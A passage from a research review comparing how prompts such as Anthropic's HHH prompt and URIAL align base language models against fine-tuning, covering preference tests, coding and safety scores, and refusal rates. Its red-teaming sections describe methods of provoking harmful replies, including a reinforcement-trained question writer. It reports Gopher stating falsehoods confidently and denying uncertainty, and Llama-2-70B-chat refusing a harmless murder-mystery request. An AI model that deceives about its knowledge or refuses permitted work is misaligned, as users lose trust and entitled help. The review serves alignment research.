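so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. By this formula, the 87% for the 13B model over the 197M model is worth about 330 points, while the 55% for the 52B model over the 13B model is worth about 35. Scores rose by a similar amount with each fourfold increase in size up to 13 billion weights and then almost stopped rising. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the raters' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, the method could not detect differences between good models, including differences that a better prompt might make.

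Since the team left unprompted models out of these tests, the judgements cannot show how much the HHH prompt improves a base model. Askell and colleagues write in their list of contributions that people significantly prefer prompted models, but the data show only that people slightly preferred the full prompt to a shorter one and to its distilled version. Even those differences are uncertain. If the 6,000 judgements were spread evenly over the fourteen pairs, each pair would have about 430, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and judgements from the same conversation are not independent. The researchers themselves report "weak evidence" that distillation made the models worse.

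The thirteen conversations left out of the single-conversation prompt make up most of the full prompt's 4,600 words, but they won over only a few raters in every hundred. One demonstration may be enough to establish an assistant's format and general manner, with the rest adding little. Or the raters may have missed what the rest added, as they seem to have missed differences between the two largest models.

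The judgements are also poor evidence about unseen tasks. Under the instructions that jareddk posted with the prompt, raters could make up their own tasks or use any of eight suggestions. The first suggestion is writing an essay from bullet points, which one of the prompt's fourteen conversations demonstrates. Others, such as explaining a legal contract or fixing JavaScript code, resemble tasks in the prompt, where the assistant explains a physics abstract and writes Python. The instructions do not mention harmlessness.

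### Prompted and fine-tuned Gopher

DeepMind fine-tuned a copy of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue extracted from web pages, then asked people to compare it with the prompted model. At each turn, participants saw one reply from each model and chose between them. Across 1,400 ratings, they preferred the fine-tuned model 50% of the time (±4 points), a tie the team had not expected.

Each conversation had to continue with one of the two replies, and a model may do better when the earlier replies are its own. The team therefore ran two versions of the test, one that always continued with the prompted model's reply and one that always continued with the fine-tuned model's. In the second version, participants preferred the fine-tuned model 49% of the time.

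However, both models received the dialogue prompt, so the tie means only that fine-tuning added nothing participants could notice beyond the prompt's effect. The study did not test a fine-tuned model without the prompt. The team's filter had also picked the training dialogues by their layout, and nobody had selected them for helpful answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced the following month, was trained on responses that contractors had written or ranked for quality, and the tie provides little evidence about that kind of training. A margin of four points is also as large as the preference that Anthropic's raters showed for the full prompt over distillation, so the study could have missed an effect of that size.

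### The cost to other abilities

Changes that make a model behave better may also make it less capable, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The HHH prompt could cause this loss by putting thousands of words about unrelated topics, such as pasta and parenting, before the problem the model has to solve.

Askell and colleagues measured this with two programming tests, on versions of their models trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Python code. In HumanEval, a model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. QuixBugs is a collection of faulty programs that the team converted to the same format. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at both tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion weights did noticeably better with it. The researchers presume that the prompt confuses small models.

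An improvement is harder to explain than a loss, since the HHH prompt contains only a little Python. The way the team presented the problems may partly explain it. With the prompt, the user asks for help with the function, and the assistant replies "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct" before the model begins to write. That sentence is evidence that the code that follows will work. A larger model may be better at using such evidence, in which case the gain comes from one sentence in the test rather than from the prompt's fourteen conversations. The sentence is also false, since the function had not been written yet, and it is an odd line for an assistant meant to be honest about itself.

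On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. The layout of the passages affected scores far more than the prompt did. The evidence that prompting does little harm to large models' performance therefore comes from two similar programming tests and LAMBADA.

Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found a similar dependence on size in models trained with RLHF. It tested models of the same sizes as before on general knowledge, reasoning and reading. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved on zero-shot tests and kept their level on few-shot ones. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about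 large ones. The same applies to the 2021 prompting results, where a study limited to small models would have found that the prompt did harm on coding and on the worst toxic continuations.

### An honest manner

The Gopher team also published transcripts, which show failures that none of its scores captured. In a conversation about cell biology, Gopher correctly named dangerous strains of the bacterium *E. coli* and gave a working Wikipedia address, but also said that single-celled organisms are called prokaryotes, though many are not. In another, the user asked who won the 2021 women's US Open, and Gopher replied, "Sure! It was Naomi Osaka". The winner was Emma Raducanu. Gopher also said that French is not spoken anywhere in South America, although it is spoken in French Guiana, and gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0. When the user asked whether it was uncertain about any of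 these answers, it said no.

An honest assistant could only have answered the tennis question by saying that it did not know, because DeepMind had assembled Gopher's training text in November 2020, before the tournament took place. In other exchanges, Gopher described several kinds of black hole and then gave 15 times 7 as 5. It said that a ten-ton *Tyrannosaurus* weighed about three times as much as a poodle, and then that a poodle weighed no more than 22 pounds. It could also be unhelpful for no reason. When asked for a rhyming poem about AI, it once said that it would prefer to sing a song, though another time it wrote the poem.

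One of the researchers held these conversations and the team chose which to print, so they show that such errors happen, but not how often. The team had the impression that successes and failures were both common. It concluded that prompted Gopher is "still just a language model", and that the prompt changes which replies are likely but does not make them consistently reliable.

Some of the confidence may come from the prompt. Gopher's introduction says that the assistant "always tells the truth", and in the sample conversation it answers the factual questions correctly and then calls itself a genius. The assistant in the HHH prompt is much more modest about what it knows. Yet these demonstrations of modesty were evidently not enough to stop Anthropic's models from inventing information, and the instructions for raters warn that the AI may make up facts and website addresses.

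Askell and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a prompt only teaches a model to imitate something within the range of its training text. The model would then sound honest by copying humble experts instead of reporting what it can do. In the conversation about the Bangladeshi election, for example, the assistant says that it isn't sure, then correctly gives the winning party's total as 146 of 300 seats. People wrote both the hesitation and the answer, so the hesitation doesn't reflect what any model remembers. The smallest and largest of the seven models received the same lines, although the largest must know far more about elections. A model that imitates these lines well will sound suitably uncertain whether or not it has reason to be.

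They also thought prompting might not carry over to advanced models. Prompting works by giving a text predictor something to continue, but developers might train advanced models with a mixture of text prediction, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. For these reasons they did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour, and proposed it as a baseline for judging other methods.

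The human comparisons were poorly suited to distinguishing honest replies from replies that only sounded honest. Raters were instructed to choose the more honest reply and to check facts "if you can", but they had a reason to hurry, and a false answer with a modest caveat can look better than a true one without it.

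## Do prompted models stay harmless when people try to provoke harm?

In the largest early test, people found models with the HHH prompt no harder to provoke into harmful replies than models with a single sample conversation. Earlier toxicity results were more encouraging, but they came from fixed tests, which give every model the same inputs, chosen in advance. In an adversarial test, known as red teaming, a person or program tries to make the model behave badly and can change approach when an attempt fails.

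### Anthropic's red team

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, mostly through Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get offensive or harmful replies from an AI assistant. The workers made 38,961 attempts, each a conversation on a topic the worker chose, usually lasting one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The team assigned models at random and did not tell workers which one they had.

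The models were Anthropic's earlier base models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, each in four versions. Two versions used a preference model, a second model that scores replies for harmlessness. The team trained it on the workers' choices in conversations with the largest prompted model, so they collected far more attempts on that model than on any other.

| Version | How it produced replies | Attempts |
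|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one sample conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | Base model with the HHH prompt's fourteen conversations, or a model distilled from it | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model wrote sixteen replies and the preference model picked the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | Prompted model, trained further to earn high scores from the preference model | 7,871 |

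Ganguli and colleagues measured success in provoking harm by the workers' ratings and by the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. Plain and prompted models showed no discernible difference in the ratings and little in the scores, though among the largest models the plain version appeared less harmful than the prompted one. Larger models of either kind were no harder to provoke. The team called these results inconsistent with its earlier fixed tests.

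Larger RLHF models were harder to provoke according to the preference model, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The team acknowledged that some improvement in the preference model's scores was to be expected, since RLHF had trained the models to score well on it. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, though the team's impression was that its replies were often harmless because they were evasive. None of the four versions was safe, and even the RLHF models gave many harmful replies.

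### Could the test have missed a difference?

The number of attempts was large enough to detect a moderate effect. Across all models, workers counted about 35% of attempts as successful. If that rate applied to the largest plain model, with 1,414 attempts, and the largest prompted model, with 17,739, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/1414 + 1/17739)) ≈ 0.013

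or 1.3 percentage points. A gap of five points would have stood out.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they were not. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, and some were much better than others at provoking the models. The team repeated its analysis with adjustments for both problems and found that its main results held.

Disagreement about what counts as success is harder to correct. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they only had to separate successes from failures. Noisy ratings can make a real difference between two models look smaller than it is. Workers may also have lacked the expertise to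 judge some replies, for example to tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work.

### Fourteen demonstrations against one

The "plain" model also had a prompt. A base model with no prompt converses poorly, so the team gave the plain model one example of a three-turn conversation between a human and an assistant. The experiment therefore compared fourteen demonstrations with one, and cannot show how either compares with none.

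One demonstration may produce most of the HHH prompt's effect, as Anthropic's earlier human comparisons suggested. Or the other thirteen conversations may help with ordinary users but lose their effect once a user turns hostile, much as demonstrations do in the invented persona calculation.

Ganguli and colleagues suggested that their result differed from the earlier one because the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a conversation with a determined person. But the baseline had changed too. In the earlier test, only the prompted model received any conversation or a request for non-toxic text. In the new test, both models received at least one conversation and neither received the request. If the request or the first conversation caused most of the earlier reduction in toxicity, the two results do not conflict.

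To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run both kinds of test on the same model with zero, one and fourteen example conversations in the prompt. Speaker labels alone could be enough for the tests with zero examples, and later studies of base models used little more than that.

### How an adversary changes the result

A person who talks to a model for four turns and sees two replies each time has eight chances to get a harmful one. If each reply is harmful with probability p, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

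1 − (1 − p)⁸

If p is 5%, this probability is 34%, close to the share of attempts that workers counted as successful. If a prompt halved p to 2.5%, the probability would fall to 18%. Extra opportunities to provoke harm make any model look worse, but they would not hide the benefit of a prompt that halved the rate of harmful replies. That benefit would disappear only if attackers also adapted to the model.

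In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Gopher prompted to act as an assistant. They used Gopher without that prompt to write half a million questions that might open a casual conversation, then put each one to the prompted version. A smaller model, fine-tuned to recognise offensive remarks in dialogue, classed 3.7% of the replies (18,444) as offensive.

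The team estimated that only 2.3% of questions written this way were themselves offensive. If that share held for all half a million questions, about 11,500 were offensive, so at least 6,900 of the offensive replies answered inoffensive questions. The 3.7% figure is therefore closer to a failure rate for ordinary conversation than for an attack.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train the question writer to provoke offensive replies. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies from the same prompted model more than 40% of the time, according to the same classifier. Most of its questions were variations on one pattern, so the figure mainly reflects a single weakness in the model. Another version asked more varied questions and was about as effective as the paid human attackers whose questions the team used for comparison.

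Both rates depend on a classifier that can mistake harmless replies for offensive ones and miss offensive ones, and it looked for only one kind of harm. In separate tests, Perez and colleagues found that prompted Gopher repeated training data (some of it private), gave out real telephone numbers as its own, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely, as expected from the dialogue loop, because every reply stays in the document that the model continues.

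The study found that the prompted Gopher model was easy to provoke. It did not test Gopher with a different prompt or with fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the prompt made the model any harder to provoke.

### The baseline for Sparrow

Later in 2022, DeepMind compared prompting with fine-tuning when it introduced Sparrow, a dialogue agent based on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights. According to *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers first prompted Chinchilla with a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and a sample conversation. They then wrote 23 rules, including rules against threats, insults, harmful advice and pretending to be human, and participants tried to trick the assistant into breaking them. The researchers used these conversations to train a model to detect violations.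 Finally, they turned prompted Chinchilla into Sparrow through reinforcement learning, using that model and ratings of which answers people preferred.

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that after fine-tuning, participants could still get Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time, and that the original dialogue model broke rules "roughly 3x more often", which implies a rate of about 24% for the prompted model. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* puts that rate at 20%. By either figure, the prompted model followed the rules in at least three quarters of the conversations in which someone tried to make it break them, but fine-tuning removed more than half of the violations.

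Participants also preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the baselines. They judged 78% of its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence it gave, compared with 61% for the baseline. But the fine-tuned Sparrow scored worse than prompted Chinchilla on a test of gender stereotypes, with 0.10 against 0.06. The test is scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every reply reinforces a stereotype.

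Sparrow had an advantage in the adversarial test because it was trained on violations that participants had provoked in the same way. Its 8% violation rate may not hold for other rules or other attackers. Still, the prompted baseline shows more clearly than Anthropic's plain model what harm a prompt fails to prevent, because Sparrow combined its training with the same kind of prompt.

### Base models that refuse

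All of these models predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers have since measured how often newer base models refuse harmful requests with almost no prompt, and the results have overturned the common assumption that base models don't refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), a study of how refusal works inside chat models, still described base models as ones that "do not refuse harmful requests".

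Three months later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their fine-tuned chat versions. The base models received only the instruction and markers for the user's and assistant's turns. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", so they probably missed some refusals that were worded differently.

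Two studies from October 2026 found similar behaviour in other models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates from 16% to 48% in three base models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, whose training text is public, on 200 unsafe requests and 250 similarly worded safe ones, sampling eight replies to each. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant" as a prompt, the model refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones.

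| Base model | Released | Test | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 2023 | JailbreakBench | About half |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 2023 | BeaverTails | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | BeaverTails | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2024 | BeaverTails | 35% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2025 | XSTest | 56% |

The tests use different requests and different methods of counting refusals, so only the three BeaverTails rows are directly comparable. Kissane and colleagues also warn that small changes to the prompt can greatly change a base model's output, and advise against reading much into exact rates.

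A refusal rate alone doesn't measure how often a model produces harmful text, because a model that doesn't refuse may write nonsense instead. In the test of Olmo, 27% of the replies to unsafe requests were harmful, and about one in six was neither a refusal nor harmful. Of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested, Llama-3-8B refused most often on BeaverTails. But on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, it complied most often, 48% of the time, compared with 42% for Mistral and 33% for Qwen.

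### Did base models learn refusal from chatbot transcripts?

Since ChatGPT's release, people have posted many of its conversations online, including refusals. Recent web pages used to train a base model may therefore contain thousands of refusals of harmful requests, in nearly the same words. Developers also add such material on purpose. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that the training text for Qwen2, a successor to one of the tested models, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. The developers of Gemma 2, another of the tested models, had filtered unsafe material out of its training text. One reader doubted that models trained this way should count as base models, even though they learn by predicting text.

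The wording of the refusals supports this explanation. Many from Qwen and Gemma closely resembled those of a chat model. Olmo's training text also contains refusals, and Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from it with paragraphs that begin with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Olmo could have learned to refuse from such documents, but their presence doesn't show that it did. The team retrained Olmo on edited text to show that it had learned habits of mathematical reasoning from particular phrases, but did not repeat the experiment for refusals.

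ChatGPT transcripts in the training data cannot fully explain the refusals, because older models refuse too. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, although its training text came almost entirely from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. One comment under the post suggests that the model learned to refuse from people online, who often write that they can't help with something because they don't know how.

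Another commenter tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a collection of text from 2020. With only speaker labels in the prompt, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. With a two-sentence introduction to a chat with an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them. The introduction contained no refusals and did not mention harm, and the model's training text was too old for it to have learned to refuse from ChatGPT. But the test was informal, and the commenter described many of the refusals as incompetent. The test also lacks a refusal rate for harmless requests under the same introduction, so it does not show whether the model had become cautious about harm or less willing to do anything.

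Better evidence that training text affects safety comes from experiments that changed the text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models trained with and without added passages that reflect on the safety of the surrounding text. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against the ordinary model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time against two models trained with different versions of the added passages. None of the three had been fine-tuned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies the same approach to writing about AI, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text that varied in how it portrayed AI behaviour. It tested whether stories of badly behaved AI make a base model more likely to behave badly when a prompt casts it as an assistant. The answer was yes, according to the paper's subtitle, "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment".

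Neither experiment isolates the effect of training on chatbot transcripts. Researchers would have to train the same model once with the transcripts and once without, then compare its refusals. For now, the most plausible reading is that base models can learn to refuse from ordinary human writing, and that transcripts make their refusals more fluent and perhaps more frequent.

This makes refusals by recent prompted models harder to interpret. When Anthropic's 2021 models avoided harmful behaviour after a prompt that contained no refusals, it was reasonable to attribute this partly to the prompt. Olmo-3-7B refuses more than half of unsafe requests when prompted with only two speaker labels, so a study of a prompt's effect on such a model needs a labels-only condition for comparison. The refusal rates in the table also come from fixed lists of requests, so they do not show how often these models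 would refuse a person who kept trying. The HHH prompt made no difference against such people in 2022.

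## Can a prompt match fine-tuning?

Sparrow's fine-tuning removed more than half of the rule violations that remained with prompting alone. Prompting and fine-tuning are closer in the quality of ordinary answers. A good prompt has matched light fine-tuning several times, but it has usually fallen short of the training that companies give their own chat models, and the gap has been widest after the first reply.

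### An hour of prompt writing

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3. One received only the customer's instruction, and the other also received a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions. Two team members, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, competed to write that prompt. Each experimented with GPT-3 for an hour and entered two prompts. One of Almeida's won because it led GPT-3 to produce the outputs that the reward model scored highest.

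Contractors then judged outputs for instructions that OpenAI's customers had submitted. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (±4). These rates correspond to leads of about 300 and 155 points on the Elo scale, so the prompt closed roughly half of the gap. Fine-tuning on responses the contractors had written, without the later reinforcement learning, closed more of it.

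Another kind of fine-tuning did no better than the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on the FLAN data and another on the T0 data, using about a million examples for each. Both collections consist of established language-processing tasks with instructions attached. When contractors rated the outputs from 1 to 7, the two copies scored about as well as prompted GPT-3, whose prompt had taken an hour to write. The team concluded that the collections were not varied enough to help with customers' requests, most of which asked the model to write something.

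The test probably favoured InstructGPT. The instructions came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, and people who use such a model learn to write bare instructions. The team therefore ran a second test with inputs that customers had written for GPT-3, and InstructGPT won by similar margins. But the second test left out prompted GPT-3, because those inputs already contained whatever prompting their writers had found useful. The 71% figure also comes from a comparison with GPT-3 using the best of only four prompts, written by two people, and a longer search might have found a better one.

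### Three demonstrations in a house style

Lin and colleagues made a stronger case for prompting in 2023 with URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". They had compared token probabilities in base and chat models and found signs that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's style. If so, a few demonstrations in the right style might have much of the same effect.

The prompt opens with a system prompt, a set of general instructions, which the team adapted from the one for Meta's Llama-2-chat models. It asks for helpful, honest and safe answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging, forbids harmful content, and allows the assistant to turn down controversial requests. Three demonstrations follow:

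1. A user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.
2. A user asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The assistant lists six lawful techniques.
3. A user asks for common types of renewable energy. The assistant lists and explains five.

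In both lists, the assistant greets the user, gives numbered points that each begin with a topic and a colon, and closes with a summary and an offer of further help. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long, about a seventh the length of the HHH prompt. The shorter prompt is the same for every question, so a program can process it once and store the result.

Unlike the HHH prompt, URIAL includes a rule against harmful content and an example of refusing a harmful request. If a model prompted with URIAL refuses to help with a crime, it may simply be following the example.

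### URIAL against official chat models

To test the prompt, the team collected 1,000 instructions from existing datasets, 800 of them ordinary and 200 harmful. Half of the harmful ones came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. GPT-4 gave each answer to an ordinary instruction scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to harmful instructions for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

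| Base model | No demonstrations | URIAL | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher than the chat models that Mistral and Meta made from them. Llama-2-70B scored close to ChatGPT (4.75) and GPT-4 (4.80). Llama-2-7B scored lower than its chat version, almost entirely because of safety, where it scored 4.29 against 5.00. On the other five scores, the two averaged nearly the same, at 4.34 and 4.36.

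Safety also accounts for much of URIAL's effect on Llama-2-70B. The safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96, about 40% of the total gain across the six scores. The average of the other five rose from 3.70 without demonstrations to 4.69 with URIAL, compared with 4.60 for the chat model.

Other prompts for Llama-2-7B show how much the style and the refusal contributed. With a few demonstrations in a plain style, the model averaged 3.18. With demonstrations automatically selected from a library of 800,000 for their similarity to each question, it averaged 3.72, still well below URIAL's 4.33. The safety score rose from 1.57 to only 1.97 with the first prompt and 2.17 with the second. Examples of ordinary helpful answers evidently did not make this model refuse harmful requests.

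Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B with a shortened URIAL that kept only the system prompt and the demonstration on renewable energy, and the model scored 4.88 for safety. The written rule in the system prompt was enough without an example refusal, at least for a large model and for harmful requests that do not try to get around the rule. It is unclear whether the rule or the demonstration mattered more, because the team did not test the large model with either one alone.

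Human judges mostly saw no difference between URIAL and fine-tuning. In comparisons on 100 of the instructions, they called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs a tie. Otherwise, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the fine-tuned model (20.0% to 8.9% for Mistral and 16.5% to 8.4% for Llama).

Lin and colleagues gave two examples of damage that they attributed to fine-tuning. Mistral's chat model answered that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new one. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the prompted base model offered ten. But they did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for fine-tuning, which they thought might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

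### The second reply

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on a different benchmark, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions in eight categories, from coding to role play, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both replies from 1 to 10. The team compared nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, with their official fine-tuned versions. OpenAI gave them research access to the GPT-4 base model.

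| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, fine-tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
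| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Every model scored higher after fine-tuning than with URIAL, averaged over both replies. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored 6.50 and 8.99. The difference was less than 0.2 for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is not much more than the scores vary when GPT-4 grades the same set-up twice.

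Most of the large gaps come from the second reply. GPT-4's base model was one point behind on the first reply and four points behind on the second. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is URIAL's demonstrations, none of which contains a follow-up question. This is plausible because every new question in the prompt starts a new subject, and nothing marks where one conversation ends and the next begins. A model that continues this pattern may not treat the user's second message as a continuation of the first.

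To test this, the team had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's score for second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three other two-turn conversations to the original URIAL prompt instead, and labelling the two groups, raised the score to 6.71, which closed more than half of the gap to the fine-tuned model. The same prompt raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's score from 5.55 to 6.31, closing a little under half of its gap. Six two-turn conversations worked no better than three. Much of the weakness therefore came from URIAL's particular demonstrations rather than from prompting itself, but fine-tuned models still led by about one point.

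The subjects where URIAL fell furthest behind varied by model. Llama-3-70B had its largest gaps, about 3.5 points, in coding, mathematics and extracting information from text. GPT-4 had its largest gaps in the humanities and writing, and its smallest, 0.8 points, in mathematics. These differences are rough estimates because each category has only ten questions.

### What the prompt contributes

Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the settings used to pick tokens, mainly the temperature and the repetition penalty. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text. URIAL's developers used a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty, whereas MT-Bench by default varies the temperature with the subject and has no penalty.

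With URIAL's decoding settings, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first replies without any demonstrations, and URIAL raised this to only 7.00. At a temperature of 1, with even very unlikely tokens allowed, quality dropped both with and without URIAL. The fine-tuned model did about equally well under all the settings Zhao and colleagues tried. They infer that fine-tuning reshapes the model's probabilities so that even a fairly random choice of tokens produces a good answer.

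Demonstrations made a larger difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons without demonstrations, about 8% with URIAL and 12.5% with three demonstrations from SkillMix, a dataset of detailed answers generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Untidiness may matter less when a judge grades answers one at a time than when it compares them directly. The SkillMix demonstrations may also have had an advantage because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both them and the answers the base model had to beat.

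The team then tested the parts of the prompt separately. Removing URIAL's general instructions hardly changed Mistral-7B-v0.2's scores on MT-Bench, while each added demonstration tended to improve the first reply and worsen the second. However, MT-Bench contains no harmful requests, so it could not have measured any effect of the instructions on safety. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print also contains no refusal. It replaces the stolen money and the detective with a sum about hair clips and a guide to deep-frying a turkey. Their study is therefore about helpfulness, and they name safety as future work.

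Earlier research on classification found that demonstrations work almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. The team tested whether this also holds for an assistant's demonstrations by changing the answers in URIAL. The table shows the scores for first replies.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
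| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Demonstrations containing only answers worked almost as well as complete ones, which suggests that the models mainly picked up what a good answer looks like. But when questions were paired with one another's answers, or with answers from other categories, the models did worse than with no demonstrations, and adding more of these mismatched pairs could lower scores further. With six demonstrations whose answers had been swapped, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. A text predictor should behave this way, because in a document where the answers are unrelated to the questions, the next answer will most likely be unrelated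 too.

### Do more demonstrations help?

The HHH prompt almost filled the context window of Anthropic's models, but later models can fit far more. Mistral-7B-v0.2 can take about 50 SkillMix demonstrations and Llama-3.1-8B more than 200. Long prompts of this kind clearly improve translation, summarising and classification. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they would also make a better assistant.

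First replies improved until somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations, then levelled off. Beyond 100, Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. It also levelled off on AlpacaEval 2.0, winning 11.6% of comparisons with three demonstrations, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. Second replies became steadily worse as the team added single-turn demonstrations and fell below those of the base model without a prompt.

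Lin and colleagues had also seen little benefit from a longer prompt. With eight demonstrations, including an extra one on safety, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other scores fell. Mistral-7B averaged 4.64 with a different set of three demonstrations, against 4.63 with the original three.

Choosing demonstrations carefully improved replies more than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 SkillMix examples, one at a time, as a fourth demonstration and kept the best. It raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B's first replies from 6.95 to 7.61, closing about half the gap to the fine-tuned model's 8.27. A fifth and sixth demonstration chosen the same way added only 0.2 in total, and nothing on Mistral-7B-v0.2.

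Part of this gain may be specific to MT-Bench, because the team selected the demonstrations by their scores on its questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the team did not use for selection, the fourth demonstration raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Demonstrations chosen for one base model also gave mixed results on others.

### The same examples, prompted and trained

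Official chat models have been trained on far more data than any prompt can hold, so a comparison with them mixes the question of whether a prompt uses its examples as well as fine-tuning does with the question of how much the additional examples help. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by putting between 3 and 250 SkillMix examples in a prompt and fine-tuning the same base models on between 3 and 4,000.

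For first replies, prompting with a small number of examples worked at least as well as fine-tuning on them. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods performed almost equally well with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt, which had 20 or 30. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Both methods did worse with examples from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality dataset.

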